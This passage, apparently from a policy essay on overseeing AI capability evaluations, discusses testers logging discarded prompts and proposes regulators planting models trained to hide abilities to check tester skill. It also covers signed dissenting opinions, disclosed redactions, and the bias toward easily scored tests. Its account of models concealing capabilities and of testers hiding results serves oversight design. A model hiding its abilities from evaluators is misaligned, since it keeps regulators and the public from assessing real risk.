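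Testers can record the effort they put into elicitation. The network's guidance tells them to document every prompt and setting they tried, including those they discarded, and to divide the test questions into sets. They explore on two to five questions, refine their methods on about 70 to 80 percent of the rest, and use the remaining 20 to 30 percent only for the final result. This division mainly prevents testers from overstating an ability by tuning their prompts to the questions. The record of discarded settings is more useful against concealment, because it would show that the tester had tried an adapter that raised the score from 62.7 to 99.9 percent and then gone back to the standard software.

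But a record of effort doesn't measure skill, and a tester can spend 200 hours on prompts that were never likely to work. One way to check skill is for the regulator to secretly supply a model that specialists have trained to hide a particular ability, and see whether the tester finds it. If a tester misses three out of four such abilities, the regulator has good reason to discount its next clean report. The test has to look like ordinary work, or the tester will try harder than usual.

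### Made, but not necessarily right

Most of these measures prove that someone made a judgment at a certain time and on certain evidence, but not that the judgment was right. If an expert signs and timestamps the sentence "the model gives little real help to a beginner", nobody can later replace it with a stronger or weaker one, and the expert can't deny having written it, but the sentence may still be false.

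Such a record is useful because testers can conceal disagreement among themselves. Suppose four members of a testing team think a model is safe and the fifth thinks it is dangerous. If the team reports only that it "concluded that the model is safe", the regulator won't learn about the fifth member's view. If each member has to sign a separate opinion before the team meets, and the regulator receives all five, the developer can keep a dissent from reaching the regulator only by winning over every member in advance. Unlike the reports in Baliga's scheme, these opinions don't need to match for anyone to get paid, so an honest dissenter loses nothing. The developer can still, however, choose a team whose members all think alike.

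The regulator should also learn what the opinions are based on. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Their agreement allowed METR to state that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Public readers therefore know that they must take METR's conclusion partly on trust. A regulator could ask for the same disclosure with the redacted evidence attached.

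### The pull towards easy scoring

Rules of this kind work best for tests with clear answers, so they may encourage testers to run more of those tests and fewer others. The network's guidance warns that automation can pressure testers to measure what a machine can easily score instead of what they want to know. Strict checks on records give testers another reason to prefer easily scored tests, because those tests are easier to defend.

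AI research already leans toward problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, which makes models easier to train. Safety research has a similar pattern. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, and the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. The three chose these problems partly because they could test fixes with a benchmark instead of relying on fallible human judgment. Someone still has to decide which benchmarks are worth improving, as frmsaul (2026) points out in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*. Some questions, such as whether a safety method will keep working on smarter models, are also hard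 to turn into a score.

Measurement can sometimes replace opinion. *TasteVal* (2026) tests research judgment by taking the best human attempt at each task as the standard to beat. The human experts get a fixed amount of computing power and time, and an AI model that writes the code. The test avoids the disagreements in TASTE because the experiments produce a result. But it rewards only judgment that succeeds within those limits, so an idea that needs two years to show results would score badly.

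A regulator can resist the pull toward scored work by also paying for some that has no score. It might require 100 hours of open-ended examination as well as the 500 attempts at the hospital test, and pay the same fee for those hours whatever the result. The tester would have to hand over the transcripts but wouldn't have to justify each idea in advance. If the tester finds something alarming, they can build a repeatable task around it, and the next tester can run that task 500 times with a program grading the results.
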